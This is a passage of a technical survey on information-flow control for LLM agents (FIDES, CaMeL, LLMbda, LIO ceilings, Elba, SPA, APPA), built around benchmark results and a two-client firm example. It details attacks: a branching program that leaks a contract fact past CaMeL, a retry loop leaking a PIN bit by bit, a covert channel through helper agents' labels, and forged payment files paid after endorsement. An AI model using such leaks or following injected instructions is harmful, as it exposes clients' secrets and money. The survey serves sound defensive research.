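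Hiding data can also lead an agent to make poor decisions without breaking any rule. One banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The agent could see amounts and dates, but the descriptions were hidden in variables. It judged a large payment suspicious without reading its description, and changed the password. The harness allowed this because the context was still trusted.

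Kolluri and colleagues think these comparisons overstate how much label checks hinder an agent, because the protected agent fails a task whenever the harness refuses a necessary call, while the unprotected agent acts freely. Real products usually ask a person to approve consequential actions, so they instead count the approvals needed for the tasks an agent completes. On AgentDojo, basic label tracking cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. Their own agent, Prudentia, also gives the model information about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. FIDES needed up to 1.9 times as many approvals as Prudentia.

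### The release in Microsoft's Agent Framework

In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its software for building agents, as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) tries it on a bug report with an injected instruction, much like the one aimed at A's configuration file. The agent can open a file of secret keys, but doing so makes the context private. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the harness blocks the post or asks the user to approve it.

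The comment tool's limit applies to the whole context, not just to the text of the comment. This is stricter than the permitted-flow policy.

The release would not keep the two clients apart, though. Its confidentiality levels, from lowest to highest, are public, private and user identity. Both clients' files would count as private, so the harness could keep them off the tracker but would let the assistant copy B's prices into A's folder. The firm would need client sets or reader lists, which Microsoft's MCP prototype supports.

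Missing labels are another risk. According to the May announcement, FIDES treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. Microsoft's documentation gives the default as untrusted and public, and describes this as failing closed. That default fails closed for integrity but not for confidentiality. Under either default, if the firm forgets to label the tool that reads A's files, their contents are treated as public and the assistant can post them. The documentation also describes a trial mode that tracks labels without blocking anything, which the firm could use to look for missing labels.

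### CaMeL and the branch not taken

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also uses the dual-LLM pattern, but its planning model writes a whole program instead of choosing one tool call at a time. The model writes the program from the user's request, before any untrusted data arrives. An interpreter then runs the program, labels each value by its source and checks the labels before each tool call. When the program needs information from untrusted text, a quarantined model reads the text. Because the program can branch and loop, its actions may depend on data that the planning model never reads.

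CaMeL also guards against implicit flows, which explicit secrecy ignores. Suppose a program for the firm contains this line:

```
if contract.has_penalty: post_comment("ready")
```

CaMeL blocks the comment because it labels the branch as well as the data. The condition comes from A's contract, so everything inside the branch runs at {A}, and the comment tool rejects calls with that label. Researchers call the label of the current branch the program-counter label.

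Garby and colleagues found that a longer program gets past this check. The following version applies their example to A's contract:

```
1  clause = True
2  tmp = True
3  if contract.has_penalty: tmp = False
4  if tmp: clause = False
5  if clause: post_comment("ready")
```

| After line | Contract has a penalty clause | Contract has none |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | clause = True (∅), tmp = True (∅) | clause = True (∅), tmp = True (∅) |
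| 3 | tmp = False ({A}) | tmp = True (∅) |
| 4 | clause = True (∅) | clause = False (∅) |
| 5 | posts "ready" | posts nothing |

If the contract has a penalty clause, line 3 changes `tmp` and raises its label to {A}. The program then skips line 4 because of the secret, and since that line does not run, the interpreter leaves the label of `clause` unchanged. `clause` now holds the answer under a public label, so line 5 passes the check. J. S. Fenton described this kind of leak in 1974.

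The problem is that CaMeL raises a variable's label only in runs that change the variable. Under the no-sensitive-upgrade rule, which Thomas Austin and Cormac Flanagan introduced in 2009, a program inside a branch labelled x may change a variable labelled y only if x ⊑ y. Otherwise, the program stops. On line 3 the branch is labelled {A} and tmp is labelled ∅. Since {A} ⊑ ∅ is false, the program stops there if the contract has a penalty clause. If the contract has none, the program finishes without posting. The tracker looks the same in both cases, and an observer can learn about the clause only from whether the program finished, which termination-insensitive noninterference allows.

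The rule also stops some harmless programs, including one that changes tmp on line 3 and never uses it again. A programmer can avoid this by labelling variables {A} before the branch. If tmp and clause both start with the label {A}, the interpreter lets lines 3 and 4 run and blocks the comment on line 5.

### The retry loop outside the labels

Models sometimes write programs that fail, so CaMeL runs its interpreter inside an ordinary Python loop that prompts the model for a new program after an error. The loop doesn't track labels, and each attempt starts with a clean context even though it depends on earlier failures.

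One failed attempt can reveal one bit of secret data. A program could deliberately break a rule if the first binary digit of A's alarm PIN is 1 and finish normally if it is 0, so its success or failure would reveal the digit to the loop. After 14 such attempts, one for each binary digit, the loop would have the whole PIN, and a new program could include it as an ordinary public number. CaMeL censors the error messages that it returns to the model, but Garby and colleagues point out that this gives no formal guarantee.

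To close the leak, the system must also track labels through the loop, so that a retry caused by a secret carries the secret's label.

### Labelled conversations in LLMbda

LLMbda treats the conversation with the model as data that the program can change, with a label of its own. Four operations act on it:

| Operation | What it does | Label |
|---|---|---|
| send | adds a prompt to the conversation | the conversation's label rises to cover the prompt |
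| recv | gets the model's reply and runs it as code | the code runs at the conversation's label |
| fork | does some work in a copy of the conversation, then discards the copy | the original conversation keeps its label, and the result keeps its own |
| clear | empties the conversation | the label drops to that of the current branch |

With fork and clear, a programmer can build a quarantined model in one line. The symbol @ stands for send followed by recv:

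```
fork (let _ = clear in @("Summarise this contract: " + contract))
```

The program copies the conversation, empties the copy and asks for a summary there. The summary is labelled {A}, but the main conversation stays at ∅, so the assistant can still post "We're looking into it". Without fork, the contract would enter the main conversation, and everything the model wrote after that would carry {A}. FIDES and CaMeL build the separation between two models into their designs, whereas an LLMbda programmer can choose at each point whether to use it.

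The no-sensitive-upgrade rule also applies to conversations. In an example from Garby and colleagues, a program tells the model that x is false. If a secret is true, the program then tells the model that x is true. Finally, it asks the model for x. Without the rule, the conversation would be labelled secret when the secret is true and public when it is false, so a public reply of "false" would reveal that the secret is false. LLMbda stops the program when it tries to send the second message, which is inside the branch that depends on the secret.

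A machine-checked proof shows that LLMbda programs satisfy TIPNI, the probabilistic form of noninterference, even when they include code that the model writes during the run. The proof holds whatever the model writes, so a hijacked model can't break the guarantee by producing strange code. The theorem for FIDES covers one planning loop, and CaMeL has no comparable theorem.

Garby and colleagues wrote the LLMbda interpreter in Lean and proved that its outcomes have the probabilities used in the security theorem. The theorem therefore applies to the interpreter people run, whereas formal proofs often cover only a simplified version of a system. They assume that the model draws each reply from a fixed distribution that depends only on the conversation so far. A provider that let one conversation affect another would break this assumption. The theorem also treats tools and data sources as part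 of the program, so whoever connects LLMbda to a real bank or file store must label the data correctly and put checks on the tools that need them.

### An agent that practises first

Keeping the retry loop inside LLMbda creates a practical problem. If a program fails after reading a stranger's file, the error message is untrusted. Sending that message to the model makes the conversation untrusted, along with every program the model writes afterwards.

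Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues built in LLMbda, avoids this by practising on artificial data, where the model can write, run and repair its program without reading anything untrusted. Once the program works, Randori runs it on the real data. Practising first also prevents a half-finished program from repeating a payment when it is run again. But practice doesn't reveal every error, in particular refused flows, and many errors in the real run can't be caught.

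The model may include endorsements in its program, marking certain untrusted data as trusted. It must choose them before the program reads any outside data, so an injected instruction can't add one.

### The banking test

In 2026 Garby and colleagues tested Randori on AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2, Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5. They paired each of 16 user tasks with each of nine attacks and ran every pair three times with each model, for a total of 1,296 runs. Two attacks succeeded, both with GPT-5.2.

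They also ran CaMeL with two of these models. The table shows how many of 48 runs completed the user's task when there was no attack.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori, labels enforced | 36 | 31 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 | 34 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 | 18 |

Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policy checks turned off. Turning those checks on roughly halved CaMeL's score. TypeGuard, an agent built on an older label-tracking library called LIO, had a similar drop on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, from 15 of 21 to 8.

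The test is too small to show that Randori and the unchecked CaMeL are equally useful. The 48 runs cover only 16 different tasks, and the 95% confidence intervals extend about 20 percentage points on either side of each score. The comparison with the checked CaMeL is also imperfect, because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and can endorse data. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, Randori's score fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen and from 31 to 26 with MiMo.

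The benchmark's attacks are also a weaker test of what the labels add than the total suggests. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a tool call or file that would never appear in a program written for the user's task. For example, an attempt to steal money fails if the program only summarises recent transactions. Label enforcement could make much difference only in the other 47 pairs, or 423 runs. Even with its policy checks off, CaMeL resisted all 141 attacks on those pairs with GPT-5.2 and 138 of 141 with MiMo.

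Fixing the program in advance doesn't always restrict what the program can do. In one task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With its checks off, CaMeL generated a program that could call any tool the file named. An attacker who controlled the file could choose the agent's actions, and two attacks succeeded this way.

### What the two successful attacks mean

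Both successful attacks on Randori paired the same user request with the same injected request. The user asks the agent to read a text file and make the payment it describes, and the attacker replaces the file's contents with a different payment request. The payment tool accepts only trusted data, so Randori's program endorsed the file's contents as trusted before reading them, and then paid the attacker.

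Neither attack contradicts the theorem. Endorsement preserves the secrecy guarantee, but Garby and colleagues don't claim that endorsed data is trustworthy. Once the program had marked the file as trusted, the payment tool's check could no longer protect the user from whoever wrote the file.

Without endorsement, LLMbda blocks the attack, but it also blocks the payment the user wanted. A real bill and a forged one arrive in the same file with the same label, so no rule based only on labels can accept one and refuse the other. The CaMeL team encountered the same case in its own tests and classified it as outside the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop.

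The user could check the bill before the agent pays it, or the bank could store it where strangers can't change it. An effect ceiling that lets the agent pay only known suppliers, up to a fixed amount, would also keep the agent from paying a stranger, even after it has endorsed a forged bill.

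## Choosing the label ceiling

Besides an effect ceiling, the firm can set a label ceiling, the highest label that the assistant's context may reach in a session. The older literature calls this clearance. In the example with five tool calls, if the ceiling had been {A}, the harness would have refused to open B's crash log, and the last notes for A would have gone through.

### The read and write checks

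Stefan, Russo and colleagues (2012) give exact rules for a ceiling in LIO, their Haskell library, in *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions*. They took the idea from two experimental operating systems, Asbestos and HiStar. LIO keeps two labels for a running program: the current label L, which for an agent is the context label, and the ceiling C.

- The program may read data labelled x if L ⊔ x ⊑ C. L then rises to L ⊔ x.
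- The program may write to a place labelled x if L ⊑ x ⊑ C. L stays the same.

L rises as the program reads, and writes below L fail. The program can't lower L, and it can lower its ceiling C but never raise it. Since L is always at or below C, the read check reduces to x ⊑ C. What the program can read therefore depends only on the ceiling, while what it can write also depends on what it has already read.

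Suppose the firm sets the ceiling to {A} and the assistant starts at ∅.

| Step | Request | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Save a file in B's folder | ∅ ⊑ {B} holds, but {B} ⊑ {A} is false | refused |
| 2 | Post on the tracker | ∅ ⊑ ∅ ⊑ {A} | allowed |
| 3 | Read A's crash log | ∅ ⊔ {A} ⊑ {A} | allowed, L rises to {A} |
| 4 | Post on the tracker again | {A} ⊑ ∅ is false | refused |
| 5 | Read B's crash log | {A} ⊔ {B} ⊑ {A} is false | refused |
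| 6 | Save notes in A's folder | {A} ⊑ {A} ⊑ {A} | allowed |

Steps 2 and 4 are the same request, perhaps in the same words. At step 2 the comment can't depend on A's log, because the assistant hasn't opened it. After step 3 the harness refuses every comment. *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (Buiras, Stefan and Russo, 2015) gives the example of a program that can't publish even the number 42 after reading a secret. An assistant that has to acknowledge and investigate a bug report should post the acknowledgement first. This works only if the session starts at ∅. If Carol pastes a line of A's log into her request, the context starts at {A}.

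When LIO blocks an operation, it raises an error that the program can catch, so the assistant can skip B's log at step 5 and still finish its notes. The error reveals nothing about the log's contents because the check uses only labels, which LIO treats as public.

### What the ceiling adds to noninterference

A harness could enforce only the ceiling, checking reads against C without tracking L. With a ceiling of {A, B}, the assistant could then copy B's prices into A's folder or post them on the tracker, because any secrets beneath the ceiling can mix. If the harness also tracks L, it refuses both writes. Tracking L keeps the clients' data apart under any ceiling, but the firm has to accept more refused writes.

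With labels tracked, noninterference holds even at the highest ceiling, but Stefan and colleagues argue that a lower one is still useful, mainly because of covert channels. In their example, a reviewer called Clarice uses a conference reviewing system and has a conflict of interest with one paper. Label tracking lets Clarice's program read the reviews of that paper but stops it from displaying them. The program can still loop forever if a review contains certain words, so Clarice can find out whether the words are there by seeing whether the program finishes. LIO's noninterference theorem is termination-insensitive, so it permits this leak. If Clarice's ceiling excludes the review, the read fails and the program can't leak anything about its contents.

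The same reasoning applies to the assistant that hangs when A's contract has a penalty clause. Under a ceiling of {B}, the assistant can't open the contract, so the contract can't affect what it posts, how long it takes or whether it finishes. This protects A's files more strongly than a small bound on the leak from unfinished runs would, but it doesn't protect B's files, which the assistant can still read.

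Stefan and colleagues prove, as a separate theorem, that a program that starts with current label L and ceiling C can create or change only data whose label lies between L and C. They describe the ceiling as a form of access control that limits each part of a program to the data it needs, so less code handles each secret.

The upper half of the write check, x ⊑ C, comes from HiStar. Earlier systems used clearance only to limit a program's own label. Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues, in *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar*, also applied it to the data a program creates, because a program may be able to copy a file it can't read. The copy has the correct label and leaks nothing at first, but it can outlast the original, so someone who gains access later can read a file its owner meant to delete. Limiting copies also limits how long malicious software can spend leaking the contents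 over a covert channel. Agents that pass files around in unopened variables, as FIDES does, could make such copies.

HiStar's main example uses both protections. A virus scanner has to read Bob's private files, and a separate program fetches updates from the network. The updater's ceiling is too low for it to read Bob's files. The scanner's ceiling must allow it to read them, so HiStar instead gives the scanner a label that stops it from sending data to the network or the updater. Only a 110-line program may pass the scanner's findings to Bob, although the scanner has more than 40,000 lines.

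### Ten tasks under one ceiling

Suppose the firm has ten tasks for the assistant. Four need only public data, three need A's files, two need B's files and one needs both. If the firm sets one ceiling for all ten, it can choose from four. The table assumes that every label is correct.

| Ceiling | Tasks that get their data | Possible leaks if the harness enforces only the ceiling | Possible leaks if it also tracks labels |
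|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 4 | none | none |
| {A} | 7 | A's secrets to Bob and strangers | A's secrets, through covert channels |
| {B} | 6 | B's secrets to Alice and strangers | B's secrets, through covert channels |
| {A, B} | 10 | A's secrets to Bob, B's to Alice, both to strangers | both clients' secrets, through covert channels |

Bob appears in the second row because he can read the public tracker, even though the assistant can't write to B's folder under that ceiling.

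A firm that counts only the tasks whose data the assistant can get will choose {A, B}, but the assistant also has to deliver the results. Suppose each result belongs in a place with the same label as its data: public results on the tracker, A's results in A's folder, B's in B's folder, and the joint result in a folder that only Carol can open. The assistant does all ten tasks in one session, and the harness tracks labels.

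In the best order, the four public tasks come first, then A's three, and the joint task comes last. Eight results reach their destinations. B's two tasks fail anywhere after A's, because the context is then at {A, B} and can't write to B's folder. If the assistant starts with the joint task, the context stays at {A, B} and only that task's result gets through.

Under a ceiling of {A}, the best order delivers seven results. Raising the ceiling to {A, B} therefore gives three more tasks their data but adds only one result. It also exposes B's files to covert channels for the whole session.

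### A separate ceiling for each task

The firm can instead start a new session for each task, with an empty context and a ceiling equal to the label of the data the task needs.

| Tasks | Ceiling | Clients whose files each session can read |
|---|---|---|
| 4 public | ∅ | none |
| 3 for A | {A} | A |
| 2 for B | {B} | B |
| 1 joint | {A, B} | A and B |

All ten tasks get their data, and all ten results reach their destinations. With a ceiling of {A, B} for everything, each task can read both clients' files, which makes 20 task-client pairs. Separate ceilings reduce these to the seven that the tasks need. If someone hijacks a public task, it can't read any secret data. Only the joint task can mix the two clients' data directly.

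The sessions must not share unlabelled notes. If the harness enforces only the ceilings, a task for A could save A's prices in a public scratch file, and a later task for B could copy them from that file into B's folder. Tracking labels prevents this. A simpler method is to start each session with L at the ceiling, so that everything it writes carries the ceiling's label. This works for the ten tasks because every result should have the same label as its data, but it rules out posting an acknowledgement before opening A's log.

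Asbestos set a separate ceiling for each user of a website. In *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System* (Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues, 2005), each process has a send label, which tracks the secrets it may already hold, and a receive label, which limits what it will accept. Process P may send a message to process Q if P's send label is at or below Q's receive label, and Q's send label then rises to the join of the two send labels. The web server keeps a separate session for each user, with a receive label that admits only that user's data. If a session asks the database for everyone's records, Asbestos silently drops the other users' rows. The session can't count the dropped rows, which suits a firm that wants to hide which clients it has.

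Each stored session took about 1.5 pages of memory, or 6 kilobytes. A new agent session is likely to use more resources, because the model has to reread any shared background.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) applies the same idea to a system for running AI agents. The operator can give each task a manifest that limits its effects and, separately, the data it may receive. When an agent starts a second agent, the new manifest can only keep or tighten those limits. Messages between agents keep their labels and must fit the recipient's limits, so an agent can't strip a label by passing data through a helper. Each outside destination has its own clearance. Zhang recorded no unauthorised effects and no wrong refusals on a suite of 33 tasks, but this is a mild test because Zhang designed both the suite and the system.

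### Whether floating labels leak

In LIO, the current label rises when the program itself asks to read something. In Asbestos, a process's label can also rise when another process sends it a message. Krohn and Tromer, in *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System*, argue that this lets processes leak secrets through the labels themselves. They defend Flume, a rival design that extends Linux, though Krohn had also worked on Asbestos.

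The attack also applies to a group of agents. Suppose agent P is at {A} and tries to pass a two-digit secret, 01, to agent Q, which is at ∅ and can post publicly. Q starts two helpers, also at ∅, and writes down 00 as its first guess.

1. For each 0 in the secret, P sends a message to the helper in that position. Helper 1 gets a message, and its label floats up to {A}. Helper 2 gets nothing.
2. After an agreed wait, each helper that has received nothing sends a 1 to Q. Helper 2 does this. Helper 1 keeps quiet, since a message from it would raise Q's label.
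3. Q changes its second digit to 1. It now has the secret, and its label is still ∅.

Every message in the attack passes its label check. Helper 2 reveals the secret by not having received a message, and no label records that. With n helpers, the attack leaks n bits per wait. Asbestos can create helpers so quickly that Krohn and Tromer estimate the leak at kilobits per second.

Efstathopoulos and colleagues had described much the same channel in 2005. They thought it was inherent in any system that checks changing labels while programs run. Exploiting it takes more than one process, so they proposed slowing it by limiting how fast programs can start new processes.

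In Flume, as in HiStar, a process has to request a new label before the data arrives. If Helper 1 raises its label to {A}, it can receive P's message but can't write to Q. If it stays at ∅, P's message never reaches it. P also isn't told whether a message arrived. Whichever label the helper chooses, its messages to Q can't depend on P's secret.

Krohn and Tromer prove noninterference for a mathematical model of Flume, which has changing labels and run-time checks. The channel therefore comes from automatic floating, not from run-time labels in general. Their proof covers the design but not the 30,000 lines of code that implement it, and it leaves out channels through the processor, memory and disk.

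The attack doesn't work against LIO as Stefan and colleagues describe it, because LIO runs one program at a time and nobody else can change that program's label. But LIO has a similar rule for isolated blocks. A program can run part of its work in such a block with an operation called toLabeled. The block's reads don't change the outer program's label, and the block's result comes back sealed under its own label. The program must choose that label before the block starts. Otherwise, the block could read A's file or B's depending on a secret, and the result's label would reveal which file it read.

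A single assistant can therefore safely let its context label float as it reads. If the firm runs several agents that message each other, it should fix each agent's label before any message arrives.

### Sub-agents in isolated blocks

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses LIO's isolated blocks to give parts of an agent's work their own labels. In its system, Elba, the model writes Haskell programs, and a type checker examines each one before it runs. The developer decides which kinds of effect a program's type allows. If the type allows only LIO operations, every read and write must go through LIO's checks.

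An agent in Elba is an ordinary function, so a program can fetch some data and call another agent to process it. The second agent must follow the same rules as the first, or stricter ones. Zhou and colleagues want to support a policy that would suit the firm exactly, in which each customer has a separate sub-agent with access only to that customer's data.

For the two crash logs, the main assistant could stay at ∅ and start one block labelled {A} and another labelled {B}. Inside each block, the program lowers the ceiling to match and calls a sub-agent, which reads the client's log and saves notes in the client's folder. The main assistant gets back two sealed results and can still post on the tracker as long as it doesn't open them.

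The main assistant has to start both blocks before it reads either log itself, because a block's label must be at or above the assistant's current label. An assistant already at {A} can't start a block labelled {B}. A sub-agent that never finishes would hold up the main assistant, which leaves a small covert channel.

Unlike the quarantined model in the dual-LLM pattern, Elba's sub-agents keep their tools, because the label checks limit what they can do after reading something secret or untrusted. A sub-agent could read untrusted text, use tools to look up more information and return a sealed draft message that the main agent could send without opening.

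Zhou and colleagues tested Elba and CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Model | Elba, policies on | CaMeL, policies on | Elba, policies off | CaMeL, policies off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 10 | 5 | 18 | 15 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10 | 5 | 16 | 17 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 4 | 14 | 13 |

With policies on, Elba completed 37 of the 84 runs and CaMeL completed 20. With policies off, Elba completed 64 and CaMeL 61. Zhou and colleagues attribute Elba's advantage to the fact that it can read data before deciding what to do, whereas CaMeL fixes its program in advance. The policies also differed. Under Elba's, an agent that reads untrusted data keeps only the privileges of the data's source. Elba took about three times as long as CaMeL, mostly because it made more calls to the model.

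Both systems resisted every standard attack even with the policies off, so those attacks couldn't show whether the policies improved security. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated an attacker who always succeeds in hijacking a sub-agent. Whenever a sub-agent received data containing an injection, they deleted its real task and gave it only the attacker's text. They made 735 runs with each model.

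Between 16% and 42% of the injections succeeded with policies off, depending on the model, and none succeeded with policies on. AgentDojo counted 29 runs with policies on as successful attacks because the agent had opened a particular web page, but Zhou and colleagues reviewed them all and found no violation. The policies also reduced the share of user tasks completed, from 67–76% to 40–48%.

This is good evidence that the label checks still work after a model has been hijacked, which is when the firm would need them. But Zhou and colleagues didn't compare different ceilings, so their results measure the drawbacks of label tracking, not the benefit of a lower ceiling. The case for a low ceiling rests on LIO's theorem and on counts like the one for the ten tasks.

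### Setting the ceiling and reading the refusals

The firm can work out a ceiling from the task. In Carol's crash investigation, the assistant must acknowledge the bug report in public, read A's log and save notes for A.

1. List the data that the task can't do without, including the request itself and any saved notes. The join of their labels is the ceiling. Carol's task needs the bug report and A's log, so the ceiling is ∅ ⊔ {A} = {A}. B's log might be useful, but the task doesn't need it.
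2. List the places where the results must go. Each must be at or below the ceiling, and the assistant must write to it before reading anything that would rule it out. The acknowledgement therefore comes before the log.
3. Look for results that depend on secrets and must go somewhere lower, such as a public explanation of the crash. No ceiling makes these possible. The firm has to release the information on purpose or leave it out.
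4. If different parts of the task need different clients' data, give each part its own session or sub-agent, and start them before the main assistant has read either client's files.
5. Set the ceiling in the harness before the assistant reads any outside text. The assistant may lower it, but only a person should be able to raise it, preferably by starting a new session.
6. Ask for a file above the ceiling and confirm that the harness refuses. Also check what a blank setting means. In Agent libOS, a missing list of permitted effects sets no limit, while an empty list forbids them all. In an older format, an empty list also meant no limit.

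Once the assistant is running, the failed check shows what to change.

| Refusal | Failed check | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Read of data labelled x | x ⊑ C | the ceiling is too low, or the task doesn't need the data |
| Write to a place labelled x | L ⊑ x | the assistant has already read too much |
| Write to a place labelled x | x ⊑ C | the ceiling is too low, or the destination is wrong |

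Raising the ceiling doesn't help when the harness refuses a comment on the tracker, as in the middle row. The ceiling didn't block the comment, and a higher one lets the assistant read more, which can only lead to more refusals of this kind. The remedy is to post the comment earlier, split the task or lower the ceiling.

A ceiling is probably too high if sessions regularly end with the context label well below it. For example, if sessions with a ceiling of {A, B} nearly always end at {A}, most of them never needed B's files. Another sign is that a task for one client fails because the assistant looked at the other client's data.

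A ceiling is too low if the harness keeps refusing reads that Carol then approves by hand, or if the assistant's reports lack information from files it couldn't read. The most worrying sign is that staff paste extracts from A's files into their requests to get around the refusals. Unless the harness labels the pasted text {A}, the assistant can post it on the tracker.

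## Reducing label creep and releasing information on purpose

Staff who paste A's files into their requests are usually reacting to label creep, the build-up of restrictive labels until the harness refuses useful actions. An agent's context label can rise but never fall as it reads, so by the end of a long session the agent tends to have almost nowhere it can write. The firm can slow label creep by rearranging its agents or having them plan around the labels. It should try both before deliberately releasing information, because each release gives up part of the secrecy guarantee.

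### How the arrangement of agents spreads labels

Suppose one agent reads A's crash log and another writes the notes. If a coordinator passes the log between them, the label on the coordinator's context rises to {A}, and the coordinator can no longer tell a third agent what to post on the tracker. If the first agent sends the log directly to the second, the coordinator's label stays at ∅.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured label creep by simulating over 9,000 abstract tasks. Each task is a random set of tool calls, divided among several agents, and some calls need the output of others. There are two labels, low and high. Certain calls bring high-labelled data into an agent's context, and the high label spreads to every agent that receives or relays the data. The agents have lasting memory, so the label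 never comes off, and the simulation has no release mechanism.

Gregory and colleagues define utility loss as the share of tool calls that introduce high-labelled data or run in a context that already contains it. They compare each network with an ideal one, in which two agents have a direct link only if one needs the other's output. The difference, called excess loss, is due to the network and not the task. These are the results for tasks of 20 calls, four of them sensitive, with five agents making the calls:

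| Network | Route between agents | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh | direct, between any two agents | none |
| Ring | from neighbour to neighbour | about 3 percentage points |
| Hierarchy | through managers and a supervisor | about 4 points |
| Star | through one coordinator | about 5 points |

Density, the share of possible links that a network has, had a rank correlation of −0.96 with utility loss. A value of −1 would mean that the denser of two networks always lost less. Gregory and colleagues ran each network ten million times, but the correlation rests on only nine networks. It supports the view that denser networks tend to lose less utility, but it doesn't measure how much an extra link would reduce the loss.

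Utility loss also fell as the number of agents rose from 5 to 20, because each agent has a separate context. But someone has to monitor the links between agents, and a mesh of five agents has 10 links while a mesh of 20 has 190. Gregory and colleagues suggest that a sparse random network could come close to a mesh while using 70% fewer links. However, their five-agent sample of that network had a density of 0.7, so it saved only 30% of the links.

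Giving the sensitive calls to a few agents reduced the loss in every network. For the firm, this supports having one agent read A's files and another read B's, each linked directly to the agents that need its results.

The simulation didn't use a language model, so we can't tell from it how many more tasks real agents would finish. A model might find another route after a refusal, or lose track of a job split among 20 agents. The measure also counts every call in a high-labelled context as a loss, even one that the rules allow, such as saving A's notes in A's folder. With only two labels, the simulation can't represent the mixing of A's data with B's. It assumes that a coordinator takes on the label of whatever it relays. A coordinator that forwards sealed results without opening them, as in Elba, would keep its own label, which should remove much of the star's disadvantage.

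Labels spread even in the ideal network, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that structure alone can't prevent the loss.

### Planning around the labels

Label-aware planning, which Kolluri and colleagues added to FIDES in Prudentia, can avoid unnecessary refusals. Before opening a variable that contains untrusted text, the model is supposed to call a planning tool, explain why it needs the text and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

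If the model does need the text, it can either ask the user to endorse it, which keeps the context trusted, or open it as it is and ask for approval of each consequential action later. If an email lists ten jobs that each need such an action, endorsing the email takes one question instead of ten. But if the agent only has to summarise the email, it can open the text without asking anything.

With OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without human approval. FIDES completed 50.1%, an agent with basic label tracking 35.5%, and an agent that asked for approval before every consequential action 24.3%. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% compared with 75.7%.

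Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the user would grant these approvals and did not test whether people make good decisions when asked. An endorsement also covers everything in the text, so a user who endorses the email with ten jobs also endorses an eleventh that an attacker has added.

Prudentia can request endorsement but not a general lowering of secrecy. Kolluri and colleagues left out the second kind of request because whether a private fact may be released depends heavily on the situation. They prefer to have Prudentia ask about each outgoing call.

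### Checking a whole plan in advance

In the example with five tool calls, the assistant discovered at the last step that it couldn't save its notes. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) avoids such late failures by checking the labels of a complete plan before any tool runs. The model writes the plan in a small language with six kinds of step. A checker then works out the label at each step and examines both branches of every condition, because either one could run.

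SPA also stores each result with its label for use in later requests. It shows the planning model only a description of each result, so secrets and injections in old results don't enter the model's context. When a later request needed a stored result, the plan retrieved it 89.9% of the time with label checks on.

If a plan fails SPA's check, the request ends and the model doesn't get another try. Girrens and Wang chose this so that nobody could use the checker's answers to adjust an unsafe plan until it passed.

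On AgentDojo, SPA completed 53.0% of tasks without the checks and 29.0% with them. On a version with several linked requests, the share fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. On the standard version, the checker stopped about 53% of runs, mostly because the plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data. Attacks had succeeded in only 0.4% of runs without the checks, so the benchmark left little room to measure any benefit from them. Girrens and Wang suggest recovering some of the lost utility with finer labels and limited endorsements.

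### Ways out of a refusal

In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) ask what could make a blocked call acceptable. Reading more documents can't do this. If Bob is missing from the context's reader list, he stays missing, because each new document can only shorten the list. Reading can likewise lower trust but never raise it.

When APPA refuses a call, it searches the policy for permitted ways forward and offers them to the agent:

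- An authority, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, approves this exact call. The context label doesn't change, and the approval can't cover a second call.
- A registered program removes the sensitive parts of the data and gives the result a new label.
- The agent carries out a missing prerequisite, such as logging a legal check before sending a contract.
- If the next read would restrict the context, a child copy of the agent does the reading, and the parent keeps its label.

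The child starts with the parent's conversation and label. If it started with a clean label, the parent could escape its restrictions by creating a child. The child can return an answer in a form that the parent chose beforehand, such as true or false or one item from a fixed list. This limits how much information the child can return, but a hijacked child can still return a false answer. The firm's policy still has to specify the answer's label, because the fixed form doesn't make the answer public.

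Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on 20 office scenarios of their own. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it completed 88% of 200 runs, compared with 56.5% without child copies and 35% without the suggested remedies. No attacks succeeded in any version, so the recovery routes account for the extra completed work. The scenarios were written to exercise these routes, so ordinary office work might benefit less.

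On AgentThreatBench, a third-party benchmark, APPA completed 64–77% of tasks, depending on the model and prompt, and no attacks succeeded in 720 runs. An agent without APPA completed 83–98% of tasks, but 12–67% of attacks against it succeeded.

APPA guarantees that whenever a call goes ahead despite failing a release rule, the log contains a specific approval from someone with the authority to give it. It doesn't claim noninterference.

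### Two kinds of exception

Declassification lowers the secrecy label of selected data, as when the firm publishes one fact from A's files. Endorsement raises the trust label of selected data, as when Carol checks a stranger's bug report and lets the assistant act on it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns against granting trust automatically when a signature proves who wrote something, since the text may still be wrong or harmful.

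LLMbda has an exact rule for endorsement. With labels written as (secrecy, integrity), the result gets the label

branch ⊔ (secrecy of the value, integrity of the target)

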